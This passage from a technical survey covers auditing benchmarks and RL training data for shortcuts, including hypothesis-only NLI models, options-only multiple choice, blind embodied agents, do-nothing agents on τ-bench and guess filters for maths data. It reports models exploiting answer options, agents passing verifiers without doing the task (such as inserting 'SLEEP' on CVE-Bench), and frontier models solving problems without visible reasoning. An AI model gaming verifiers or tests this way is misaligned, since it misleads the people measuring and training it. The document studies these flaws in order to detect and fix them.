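An earlier paper, *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), used edits for training as well as testing. Paid crowd workers reversed the verdict of film reviews while changing no more than necessary. For SNLI, workers rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. Training on the originals and the edits together weakens accidental links between words and labels. For example, "horror" was a sign of a negative review in the original data, but workers left the word in place when they made a review positive, so it no longer predicted the verdict in the combined data.

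The SNLI pairs with a rewritten premise are a hard test because the hypothesis stays the same but its original label is never correct. A hypothesis-only model trained on all of SNLI scored 15.4% on them. BERT, trained on the same data with both sentences, scored 90.4% on ordinary pairs and 54.3% on the rewritten ones.

The fairest way to test the edits as training data is to keep the amount of data fixed. BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs scored 77.8% on ordinary test pairs and 44.6% on pairs with a rewritten premise. When edited pairs made up about four fifths of a training set of the same size, its score fell about 4 points to 73.5% on the ordinary test and rose 20 points to 64.6% on the edited one. A hypothesis-only model scored 60.2% on the ordinary test when trained on the original pairs but 44.0% when trained on the mostly edited set, because the edited data attaches different labels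 to the same hypothesis.

### Evidence that models read the rest of the input

Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether models learn to use the premise without such help. They trained RoBERTa on ordinary SNLI data, where it scored 70% with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. They then picked test examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple model based on words and short phrases had labelled correctly, since these were likely to contain clues. For 300 of these, one researcher rewrote the premises by hand to change the label, leaving the hypotheses unchanged. The other labelled the edited examples without seeing the intended answers.

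In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking an ox through a lush green field, which makes the hypothesis false. In the new premise, she sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara.

RoBERTa, given both sentences, labelled 73% of the edited examples correctly, compared with 16% for the simple model. It scored about 75% on 300 edited examples from a related task. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have failed most of the edited examples, so RoBERTa was clearly using the premise. But its accuracy varied with the type of edit. It was 90% on contradictions edited into entailments and only 42% on neutral pairs edited into entailments, although each figure is based on just 50 examples. Srikanth and Rudinger therefore call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs".

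Elazar and colleagues automated this kind of test and got more mixed results. They take an example for which the model predicted a relationship such as entailment, and replace the premise with one from another example chosen at random. Two unrelated sentences should be labeled neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. The percentage of answers that change is the model's attentiveness score.

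Across ten datasets, the scores depended more on the dataset than on the model. Fine-tuned models scored 97% to 100% on RTE, a small inference dataset, but only 47% to 82% on MultiNLI. They scored at least 97.6% on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, even though partial-input baselines also do well there. Full-input models were nearly always attentive when a partial-input baseline beat the floor by less than 10 points, but at larger margins the baseline's score predicted their behavior poorly. Although VQA v2 has paired photographs, one model changed its answer for only 65% of swapped images, compared with 90% of swapped questions.

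Adding swapped pairs to the training data raised one model's attentiveness on MultiNLI from 71.5% to 99.7% and left its ordinary accuracy at 89.3%. The attentiveness score may overstate the improvement, because random sentences share few words and a model that only checks for shared words would also pass the test.

### Multiple choice without the question

To study this gap between what a model can do and what it does, researchers have looked most closely at multiple-choice questions, where they can hide the question and keep the options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open models on only the options from three benchmarks (ARC, which covers school science, MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and HellaSwag). The prompts included a few solved examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model beat a baseline that always picks the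 most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 had the largest lead, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline. HellaSwag filtered its machine-written endings only against BERT.

Balepur and colleagues tested whether the models had memorized the answers by keeping the question but making all four options identical or blank. Only a model that had memorized the correct letter could do well, and none clearly did well. They then asked about each option separately. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they were shown all the options together, so they probably compared the options, for instance by looking for the odd one out.

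A model might also infer the missing question. When Balepur and colleagues asked models to guess the question before answering it, the models were about as accurate as when they answered directly. They examined 43 ARC cases in which LLaMA-2 reached the right answer this way and its guessed question had an answer among the options. In 42% of these cases, the guessed question had the same meaning as the original.

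Newer models write out their reasoning, which gives some evidence of how they choose answers. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on three benchmarks. When given only the answer options, all 12 models beat random guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning before answering improved options-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and longer reasoning added little.

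The researchers then read 180 pieces of reasoning about ARC options. In some, the model relied on superficial clues, such as when it picked "1.5" because it was the "messiest" number. More often, it recalled facts, ruled out false statements or inferred the question. The inferred question matched the original in 83% of cases where the model's answer was right and 9% where it was wrong. Written reasoning may not reflect what caused an answer, but this reasoning did pass some checks. When the researchers planted a clue, such as a duplicate option, the models either switched answers or mentioned the clue.

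Editing a single option can expose a superficial clue. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options and correctly chose the engine, because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers changed "car engine" to "gas stove", which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

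Even a model that infers the question needs the answer options to do so, and users rarely provide them. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites a study of real conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions.

### Do models lean on the options when they can see the question?

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a contrast set from existing questions to test whether models use this shortcut. They searched six commonsense datasets for pairs of questions in which each question's right answer closely matched a wrong option of the other. They then gave both questions the same two options. Each option is correct for only one of the questions, for example "the sun" for one and "the rain" for the other, so a model that ignores the questions can't beat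 chance.

The search produced 820 questions. Twelve models, given both the questions and the options, ranked in nearly the same order on these questions as on the original data. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the prompt. Therefore, no model ranked high mainly because of clues in the options. But the rankings would also stay the same if all the models relied on such clues about equally, so the result does not show that the models ignored the clues.

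Raman and colleagues measured the size of the effect instead, with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They compared a model's accuracy when it reasons with the options in view to its accuracy when it has to write its own answer. For questions with k options, they allow for lucky guesses:

exploitation = accuracy with options − [free-answer accuracy + (1 − free-answer accuracy) ÷ k]

A model that answers 60% of questions correctly without seeing the options would reach 70% by guessing among four options on the rest. If it scores 85% with the options, its exploitation score is 15 percentage points. Nearly every model had a positive exploitation score, and reasoning models generally had higher ones.

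Some of this gap may come from the grading. The researchers checked free answers with fixed rules, so a model that made a small rounding error could fail there but still recognise the right option. They also tried an edit that avoids this problem, replacing one option in every question with "none of the above". In a quarter of four-option questions, the replaced option was the correct one. Most models scored 2 to 15 points lower, even though they had worked on the question before seeing the options. This suggests they had been using the options to correct their answers. Harder wrong options were not a reliable fix. Reasoning models still beat chance from the options alone on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four.

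### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

Datasets of failed AI agent runs show why an audit needs both partial-input baselines and edited examples. Each example is a log of one run, and a model called a judge has to name the step that caused the failure. A good judge should compare steps, for instance to notice that an agent claims to have a book it never found.

A step's position is often enough to identify it as the one where an agent failed. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. They attribute this to how the steps were labeled. In their own data, built on τ-bench, they replayed 596 failed runs to find the first action that made the goal unreachable, and only 66 runs had one. In the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded,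 and by convention the label marks the step where it stopped. On the runs with such an action, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

They recommend reporting a judge's lead over the best positional rule:

positional lift = judge's accuracy − accuracy of the best positional rule

Each candidate rule always names the same step: the first, middle or last. To avoid overstating the best rule's score, the auditor chooses the rule on a random half of the runs, scores it on the other half, and averages the results over many splits. The tested methods did no better than the chosen rule on runs where the agent gave up, though several published systems still clearly outperformed it on other data.

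In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) then tested whether judges use such cues. They studied 311 runs of ALFAgent, a text-game agent, from the Who&When Pro benchmark. The benchmark's makers had inserted an error into each run by adding an instruction at one step. By accident, the agent's written reasoning stopped after that step. Picking the last step with any written reasoning therefore identifies the error step in 310 of the 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 identified it in 58.8%.

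Suppose the error is at step 12 of 30, so steps 13 to 30 have no reasoning. Xu and Gao had a language model write plausible reasoning for those steps. The cue now points to step 30, but the error is still at step 12. They define a follow rate for runs in which the judge had originally named the cued step:

follow rate = answers that move to the newly cued step ÷ runs in which the judge first named the old one

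They tested general-purpose models and two smaller models that they had fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels, each trained twice. The last row shows results for a classifier that processes each step separately and has no information about where the reasoning stops.

| Judge | Accuracy on original runs | Change after the edit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | −9.0 |
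| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 99.7–100% | −97.7 and −99.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7–100% | −35.7 and −30.9 |
| One-step classifier | 100% | −9.0 |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 did not follow the cue in any of 361 cases. The fine-tuned judges clearly depended on it, since the added text reduced their accuracy more than it did for the one-step classifier (9 points) or for Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning (4.5 points). Yet they followed the cue in at most 8.4% of cases, and most of their wrong answers were steps after the error other than step 30. An auditor who looked only at the follow rate would have concluded that these judges did not use the cue, so an audit also needs to measure the drop in accuracy and include a control that can't see the cue.

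The fine-tuning results show that a cue harmless to one model can become the main basis of another's answers after both are trained on the same data. Because the training used labels rather than rewards, the results don't show what these models would have learned from reinforcement learning.

The one-step classifier's perfect score may come from another shortcut in the text of the faulty step. Xu and Gao could not tell whether the inserted errors left traces in the wording or the mistakes were just obvious. Rewording those steps hardly changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, so at least these two models did not depend on the exact words.

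Where no one has edited the data, an auditor can still score a judge on a hard subset, the examples that a partial-input baseline gets wrong, as Gururangan and colleagues did for SNLI. Xu and Gao call this score residual accuracy. On 163 failures from another benchmark, AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one turn at a time each got 82 right, but both were right on only 36. GPT-4.1 got 46 of the 81 that the classifier missed. It did much better than the classifier on failures that agents had made on their own (54.5% against 20.0%) and worse on inserted ones (48.1% against 65.7%), so their equal totals depended on the benchmark's mix of the two.

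### What edits cost and what they miss

Gardner and colleagues' experts needed one to three minutes per edit for most datasets, or about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits. Sentence parsing took 15 minutes per example. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers 65 cents for each revision and paid other workers 15 cents for each check, for a total of $10,778. They discarded about 9% of the natural language inference data. The time and expense are modest for a test set, but a reinforcement learning dataset may need edits to long tasks with their own software environments, and someone has to update the verifier for each new correct outcome.

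Automatic edits take less work than manual ones but need checking. Elazar and colleagues inspected 50 swapped examples per dataset to see whether the correct answer had changed as they assumed. It had in 92% to 100% of cases on the datasets they kept. They dropped SNLI, where "neutral" was the right label for only 70% because the captions often mention a man or a woman and readers assume that both sentences are about the same person. Checking is simpler when a program can calculate the new answer, as with some altered mathematics problems, or when a model can earn reward only by cheating, as with coding tasks made impossible.

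Edits can also introduce artifacts. BERT could tell the crowd workers' revised film reviews from the originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on both could learn to treat them differently, although BERT could barely distinguish original from revised SNLI pairs. When reasoning models saw only the options, they chose Raman and colleagues' "none of the above" 56% of the time, more than twice as often as it was correct, apparently because they inferred that the question might be a trick.

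A model that passes may still use a shortcut that the edits left intact. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning they can show that a model fails near an example but can't confirm that it has learned the task. Targeted edits are even narrower, because the auditor must know the cue before moving it. Xu and Gao could test whether a model relied on the point where the reasoning stops only because they had already noticed that this point revealed the label.

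## Agents with their observations removed

Most of the scores so far have been for a single output, such as a label or the letter of an option. An agent takes many actions in a row, and each one changes what it observes next. The method is the same as for labels, except that researchers remove part of the input at every step. In several well-known environments, agents that can't observe their surroundings have scored nearly as well as agents with all their inputs, or better.

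### Questions about a house the agent never enters

In embodied question answering, an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house and receives a question such as "What color is the car?" It has to find the car using images from a first-person camera and then answer. EQA, the dataset that introduced the task, has 8,985 questions built from a few templates, with 72 possible answers. The published agents learned to navigate by imitating demonstrations, and some then improved through reinforcement learning.

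*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) compares the two published agents, PACMAN and NMC, with a lookup rule that uses only the question. The rule finds the same question in the training set, or the one with the most words in common if there is no exact match, and gives its most common answer. The table shows the share of test questions answered correctly, by how far from the object the agent starts. The PACMAN and NMC results are from after reinforcement learning.

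| Method | 10 steps away | 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 17.15% | 17.15% |
| Lookup rule | 48.45% | 48.45% |
| PACMAN | 50.21% | 40.76% |
| NMC | 53.58% | 44.32% |

The rule works because all but six of the 933 test questions also appear in the training set, and many of them have one dominant answer. EQA was filtered to prevent this by dropping questions whose answers had a normalized entropy below 0.5. This measure is 0 if a question always has the same answer and 1 if all its answers are equally common. But the threshold is so lenient that a question with two possible answers passes even if one of them is right 88% of the time.

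The published agents used their cameras, since their accuracy depended on where they started. When they started far away, they probably often ended up looking at the wrong thing, which made their answers worse than guesses from the question alone. An agent that scores below a blind baseline may therefore be using its observations badly rather than ignoring them.

*Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) tested question answering separately from navigation by using images from a correct path to the object. In unseen houses, a model with both the images and the question was right 64.0% of the time. A model with only the question scored 48.8%, compared with 19.8% for always giving the most common answer. The question alone therefore provides 66% of the full model's lead over that baseline, the same share as the hypothesis alone provides for BERT on SNLI. A model with only the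 images scored 44.2%, since it could narrow down the likely answers from prominent colors and the type of room.

Thomason and colleagues found no such shortcut in IQUAD V1, a similar dataset whose makers placed objects randomly in each room to balance the answers. The question-only model scored 41.7%, equal to the floor, the image-only model scored 43.5%, and the full model scored 88.3%. Embodied questions can therefore require an agent to look if the dataset's makers control what is in the rooms.

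### Finding the way without sight or instructions

Thomason and colleagues also removed inputs from agents that only had to navigate. In Matterport Room-to-Room, the agent follows a written route, such as "walk past the bar and turn right", through photographs of real homes. In THOR-Nav, it approaches a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave in a simulated kitchen. In EQA's navigation task, it walks to the object mentioned in the question. Every agent still received its previous action and information about which moves were possible, such as whether a wall blocked the way.

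The table gives results in unseen environments. For Matterport and THOR-Nav, it shows how often the agent finished close enough to the target. For EQA, it shows the agent's average distance from the target at the end, after starting 30 actions away, so lower is better. The two Matterport columns differ in training method. In teacher forcing, the agent always takes the correct step, whatever it predicted, so it sees only correct routes. In student forcing, it follows its own predictions and learns which step would have led back toward the goal.

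| Agent | Matterport, teacher forcing | Matterport, student forcing | THOR-Nav | EQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 19.6% | 21.8% | 18.1% | 4.17 m |
| Comparison baseline | 16.3% | 16.3% | 1.5% | 4.21 m |
| No vision | 22.1% | 13.9% | 3.5% | 4.64 m |
| No language | 16.6% | 13.3% | 7.5% | 4.11 m |
| Neither | 17.1% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 4.53 m |

With teacher forcing, the agent given the written route but no view of the house did better than the agent with all inputs. Student forcing reversed the order, and every agent with a missing input scored below the Matterport baseline, which picks a random direction and walks up to five steps. A partial-input score is a lower bound on the shortcut reward, so the higher score from the two training methods is the tighter bound. The best agent without vision (22.1%) did about as well as the best agent with all inputs (21.8%). An auditor who had tried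 only student forcing would have missed this and concluded that the task requires both vision and language.

Even the agent with neither input beat the baseline under teacher forcing. The training routes are regular enough for it to learn simple habits, such as walking forward a typical number of steps and not turning left immediately after turning right.

The low success rates also limit what these comparisons can establish. In Matterport homes from the training set, the full agent trained with student forcing had a success rate of 38.6%, compared with 15.4% for the agent without vision, so vision clearly helped there. The near tie in unseen homes may reflect how poorly these early agents coped with new surroundings more than how much of the task a blind agent can do. Thomason and colleagues recommend always reporting results for a version without vision and another without language, since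 many papers had removed only one of the two inputs.

### Policies that see only the clock

An open-loop policy chooses its actions from the time step alone, so it follows a fixed list of actions. If an environment always starts in the same state and responds to the same actions in the same way, some fixed list does as well as any policy that uses observations. A high open-loop score therefore shows that the environment has too little randomness to require observation.

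This problem came up early in research on Atari games, a standard test for reinforcement learning. The emulator was deterministic, so an algorithm could find a high-scoring sequence of actions and replay it without using the screen. In 2018, Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions, which make the emulator repeat the previous action with a probability of 0.25 at each step instead of carrying out the new one. A policy that uses the screen can correct for the delays, but a memorized sequence that changes action 20 times runs exactly as planned in about 0.3% of games (0.75²⁰).

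Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, found the same weakness in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a popular benchmark for teams of agents. Each agent controls one army unit in a battle against the game's built-in AI, on one of 14 maps. Ellis and colleagues used MAPPO, a leading algorithm, to train policies that saw only the time step and their own unit's number. On the maps that MAPPO did not fully solve this way, they also tried another algorithm, QMIX.

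On four maps (2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane), the open-loop MAPPO policies did as well as policies with the usual observations. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, they did clearly worse but still won often. The only maps on which neither algorithm found a good open-loop policy were 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and corridor, where six units have to hold a narrow passage against 24.

A fixed list of actions might still win on these four maps, despite the failures. On 2c_vs_64zg, open-loop MAPPO learned nothing, but open-loop QMIX did well.

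Ellis and colleagues therefore added a second test that doesn't depend on finding a winning sequence. They took policies trained by QMIX with full observations and fitted a model to predict QMIX's estimate of future reward at each moment. They then hid all of the model's inputs except the time step. On SMAC, this increased the prediction error by at most 7% of the average estimate, so the time step alone was nearly enough to tell how a battle was going.

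The new benchmark, SMACv2, draws each team's unit types at random and varies the starting positions. In some battles the two sides start as mirror images of each other, and in others the agents' team starts in the center with enemies on the four diagonals. On these maps, hiding the observations increased the prediction error by at least 12%, and the open-loop policy failed on every map, including those where ordinary policies often won.

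An environment can pass this test and still require very little observation. If only the start is random, a policy could use the first observation to choose a fixed sequence of actions. An auditor can check for this by hiding every observation after the first. The test also doesn't measure whether agents need information that only a teammate has. To test this, Ellis and colleagues built a separate version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it. Win rates were much lower in that version than when every agent could see enemies within range.

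### Doing nothing, or printing everything

Random starts don't stop an agent from earning reward by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues ran such an agent on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and also tested one that prints the entire database.

| Trivial agent | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Prints everything | 40% | 9.6% |

The agent that does nothing passes a task when no text is required and the customer's request breaks the rules, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. Other tasks also leave the database unchanged but require a piece of information, which may be as short as "4". An agent can pass these by printing the whole database, because the output includes the required text and the verifier ignores the rest. Printing the database adds 2 points on airline tasks and 3.6 on retail tasks.

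An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the agent that did nothing. It may still have solved many of the tasks that require action, but the overall score doesn't show how many. For example, an agent that passes 60% of the airline tasks could have passed all of the 38% that reward inaction and only 35% of the rest, or none of the tasks that reward inaction and 97% of the rest. Reporting separate scores for the two groups removes this ambiguity.

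Repeating each task doesn't expose the do-nothing agent either. τ-bench measures reliability as the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. An ordinary agent's score falls as k increases, but the do-nothing agent scores 38% for every k because its behavior never varies.

Pairing each impossible request with a nearly identical one that the rules allow, such as one involving a refundable ticket, would make an agent that does nothing fail one task in every pair. This would be better than deleting the impossible requests, since refusing them is part of the job. The verifier could also require the agent to give the correct reason for refusing.

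Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) later repeated the count in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* and found that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3% instead of 6.0%. The gap is about two tasks, and the two teams may have used different versions of the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also altered a successful run, and the reward fell from 1 to 0 when they corrupted one database change or made a required answer wrong. The verifier can therefore reject wrong actions and still reward inaction, so testing it only on altered solutions would have missed the fault.

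### Removing the model altogether

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the program that connects the model to its tools. Zhang and colleagues tested how much scores on their benchmark, ComtradeBench, depended on the model. In its tasks, an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable data service, removes duplicates and submits the result. A script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, compared with 97.5 for agents based on Claude and Kimi.

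One reason was that the standard harness retried failed requests, removed the duplicates and submitted the records itself, which left the model almost nothing to decide. The other was that the verifier checked the format of the submission and the agent's own report, but not whether the records were correct. Invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct ones, and an empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648.

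Zhang and colleagues then ran seven models on one task with each combination of harness and verifier. With the standard harness, all seven submitted identical files, and the repaired verifier, which compared the records with the true ones, gave them all a perfect 1.0. An auditor who had repaired only the verifier might have concluded that the task was easy. When the models had to do the work themselves, the repaired verifier gave four of them 1.0 and two of them 0. The original verifier gave one of these two 0.523, although none of its records were right.

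### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers report the score of a trivial agent. They compiled the checklist from a study of 17 benchmarks and their own experience of building benchmarks. The recommendation is in the part on reporting, and the other two parts are for checking that an agent can succeed only if it has the intended skill and that the verifier accepts only real successes.

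Several items in the first two parts of the checklist guard against the shortcuts in this section, including that guessing or listing every possible answer should not work and that the correct final state should be too complex to reach by a trivial change. The checklist also recommends an automatic solver that completes every task. The solver is a useful complement to the trivial agent, whose score of zero could also come from a verifier that rejects everything. For programming tasks, an empty or constant program can serve as the trivial agent.

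Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, and seven had flaws in their verifiers. Only GAIA met the checklist item on trivial agents, by reporting results for a search engine.

The checklist also calls for an environment that stays the same from one evaluation to the next. A generator with a random seed can meet this requirement and still provide the randomness that defeats open-loop policies. ComtradeBench computes all its data from the task and the seed, so anyone can repeat a run exactly or create a new variant by changing the seed.

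The benchmark *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) simulates 35 services, such as email, calendars and payments, and tests agents on errands that involve several of them. A trivial agent that gives one fixed, uninformative reply and uses no tools passes 0 of 397 tasks. If these tasks are a fair sample, its pass rate on new tasks of the same kind is very likely below 1%. Yang and colleagues compared *MultiVerse* with five similar benchmarks, none of which reported such a test.

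Part of the explanation is that an attempt has to pass several checks. Code checks the final state of the services, and language models judge the changes to the data and, where relevant, the final message and whether the agent followed instructions. As in τ-bench, a request for information may leave the data unchanged, but here the agent's answer also has to be right.

If a trivial agent scores zero, we know only that its own behavior doesn't pass the checks. CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks, used to count one kind of database attack as successful if the database's log contained the word SLEEP, a command that makes a database pause. An agent that did nothing would fail this check, but an agent could pass by adding the word to any query. According to Zhu and colleagues, this flaw inflated agents' scores by 32.5%. MultiVerse has errors of this kind too. Human reviewers examined 200 attempts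 by real models and found six that had passed every check without completing the task.

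## Mathematics problems rewarded by final answer

A mathematics problem is usually one short text in which every sentence matters, so it is harder to split into parts than a photograph and the question about it, or an agent's observations and the rest of its task. The verifier only compares the final answer with a stored one. The auditor therefore has to choose what to hide, and each choice tests for a different shortcut. The auditor can also show the whole problem but stop the model from working through it.

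### What to hide in a mathematics problem

One problem in MATH-500 is to find how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because n must be a divisor of 24 (2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 24). The table shows how an auditor could restrict this problem, starting with the harshest way.

| What the model gets | In the example | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | An empty prompt | A few answers are very common |
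| Topic and answer format | "Number theory; a positive integer" | Answers are predictable within a topic or format |
| The problem without its key quantities | "For how many positive integers n > 1 is [number] a perfect nth power?" | The wording hints at the answer, or the model remembers the problem |
| Answer options only | "5, 6, 7 or 8", if it were multiple choice | The wrong options are easy to rule out |
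| The whole problem, but no written reasoning | The original text | The model can guess, recall or silently work out the answer |

The floor is the score with an empty prompt. The auditor finds it by counting the stored answers, after grouping those that the verifier treats as equal, such as 1/2 and 0.5. The floor depends heavily on the range of answers. In the AIME, an American competition, an answer can be any integer from 0 to 999, so giving the same answer to every problem scores low. A collection of "how many" problems may have mostly small answers and a much higher floor.

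Giving the model the topic and format reveals patterns that don't show up in the overall answer counts. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 problems includes 100 about probability, and the answer is 1/2 for 30 of those and for no other problem. Always writing "1/2" earns an average reward of 0.03 across the dataset, but a policy that recognizes the topic can average 0.30 on the probability problems by giving that answer.

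Nobody can solve the example without the number 2²⁴, so a model that answers correctly must be using a hint in the wording or a remembered answer. New problems written from the same template can separate the two, because the hint would still work on them and the remembered answer would not. The auditor should also train the model on other problems from the dataset before scoring it, as Brown and colleagues did with their benchmark questions.

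For multiple-choice problems, the auditor can hide the question and show only the options, which are often enough for a model to beat chance. The remaining test shows the model the full problem but makes it guess the answer without reasoning. Developers already use this test to clean training data.

### Eight guesses without reasoning

*Kimi k1.5* first excludes multiple-choice, true/false and proof problems. It then prompts a model to guess the answer to each remaining problem without any written reasoning, and drops the problem if any of eight tries is right. The paper reports that eight tries are enough to remove most of the remaining problems that are easy to hack.

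If each try is right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of removal = 1 − (1 − p)⁸

The filter has a 15% chance of removing a problem if the model guesses its answer correctly 2% of the time. At 10% the chance is 57%, and at 30% it is 94%. Random guessing on a four-option question gives a 90% chance of removal, so the filter would delete most such questions even without a rule against them.

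Suppose a model's guesses are right 2% of the time on 500 problems, 10% on 300 and 30% on 200. Guessing then earns an average reward of 0.10. The filter removes about 434 of the 1,000 problems, and guessing earns an average of about 0.044 on the rest. The removed problems include about 75 from the 2% group, which the model happened to guess correctly.

The problems that remain can still reward guessing. At p = 5%, a problem has about a two-in-three chance of remaining. If a policy then guesses in all 16 outputs of a training group, at least one guess is right 56% of the time. Training strongly reinforces a rare lucky guess because, under the DeepSeek formula from the first section, a single rewarded output among 16 gets an advantage of about +3.9, more than twice the +1.73 that each rewarded output gets when four are rewarded.

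Kimi's training also encourages guessing through a length reward, which the developers add after an initial phase to discourage needlessly long outputs. Among the outputs for one problem, a correct one gets +0.5 if it is the shortest and −0.5 if it is the longest, before weighting. A short output that guesses the right answer therefore gets a higher reward than a long one that derives it.

The formula assumes independent tries, so the auditor has to sample them with some randomness. A model that always gives its most likely answer effectively gets only one try. If the prompt instead asks for eight different guesses, a model can guess every number from 1 to 8, and the filter will remove nearly all problems whose answers are small counts.

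Developers were still using the filter in August 2026. In *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason at great length with limited memory. They removed problems that small models solved without thinking at least once in eight tries, as well as problems that weak models always solved or strong models never did. They also removed questions containing words such as "How" or "Explain", because the answers to these questions may be hard to check.

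### When an immediate answer is not a guess

A model that answers at once may have solved the problem rather than guessed. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. For such a model, p measures both skill and luck, and the filter can't separate the two. A policy that solves a problem without visible reasoning three times in ten would learn from it, because its training groups contain both right and wrong outputs, but the filter has a 94% chance of discarding the problem. The filter will also discard more problems as models improve.

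Muennighoff and colleagues use small models, which reduces this loss because small models can work out less without writing down their reasoning. But a small model may miss answers that a larger policy can guess or remember.

A better check is to change the numbers and again ask for an immediate answer. Replacing 2²⁴ with 2³⁶ in the example changes the answer from 7 to 8. A model that answers 7 and then 8 is probably using the numbers, while one that answers 7 both times is guessing or recalling. The edit has to change the answer. With 2³⁰, the answer is still 7, so a model that ignores the exponent would pass.

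An auditor can also compare the immediate score with the score when the key quantities are missing. If a model is right 40% of the time with the numbers and 5% without them, most of its success depends on the numbers. It may still be guessing from them, for instance choosing a small number because 24 has few divisors, so this comparison is weaker evidence than results on a set of edited problems.

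### How curation rules affect guessing

Most published datasets use simpler rules based on the type of problem. Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) built *Big-Math* from about 643,000 problems in existing collections and wanted questions that models could not easily guess. Their filters flagged about 117,000 multiple-choice questions, 5,375 yes/no questions and 949 true/false questions. They rewrote some of the multiple-choice questions in open form, which supplied 47,010 of the 251,122 problems in the final dataset. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, while in the open version a policy has to produce the answer itself. The open version is still easy to guess if the answer is, for example, 3 and 3 is a common answer to questions of that kind.

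Another of their filters has the opposite effect and can favor problems with guessable answers. To find problems with wrong stored answers, Albalak and colleagues generated 64 solutions to each problem with a small Llama model and, for a subset, five to eight with a large one. For most sources, they kept a problem only if at least one solution reached the stored answer. A problem that neither model can solve can still pass through a lucky guess. If the small model guesses the answer 2% of the time, the problem has a 73% chance of passing on those 64 tries alone, whereas one with a long formula as its answer will almost certainly fail. Developers who use such a filter could run a guess test afterwards to remove problems that passed by luck.

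Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, also excluded multiple-choice and true/false questions. They had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each remaining problem up to eight times and kept those where its most common answer was correct. This is stricter than requiring one success in 64, since scattered guesses rarely agree. It does little to remove problems whose answers the model remembers, or problems where a wrong argument leads it to the right answer every time.

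They then dropped problems that R1 answered in fewer than 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and removed some of those that took 2,000 to 4,000, leaving about 49,000 problems. They wanted to remove problems that need little reasoning, and the rule probably also removes some problems whose answers R1 recalls immediately. But length is an unreliable sign of guessing, because a model can write thousands of tokens, fail to solve the problem and then guess.

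Chen and colleagues also exclude overly long or complex answers, which makes checking easier but leaves a larger share of answers short enough to guess. *rStar2-Agent* (2025), from Microsoft, keeps only problems with integer answers, because integers are easy to compare with a stored answer, whereas verifiers often reject a correct formula written in a different form. How easy an integer is to guess depends on its range, and under this rule the dataset can include answers like 2 as well as safer ones like 83,521.

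*Magistral* (2025), from Mistral AI, keeps multiple-choice problems but rewrites them without options, which has the same effect on guessing as the rewritten part of Big-Math. Some questions can't be converted this way. For example, "Which of the following is a prime number?" has many correct answers without the options. None of these format rules measures how often a model guesses right, so a guess test is still useful after applying them.

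### Better wrong options

Removing the options also removes wrong answers that experts may have chosen to match common mistakes. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (March 2026) therefore keeps the options and tries to improve them. It divides the reward into two parts, one earned with correct reasoning and one earned despite faulty reasoning. For a question with n options, it models the chance of a correct choice after faulty reasoning as:

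chance = (1 − λ) × s + λ ÷ n

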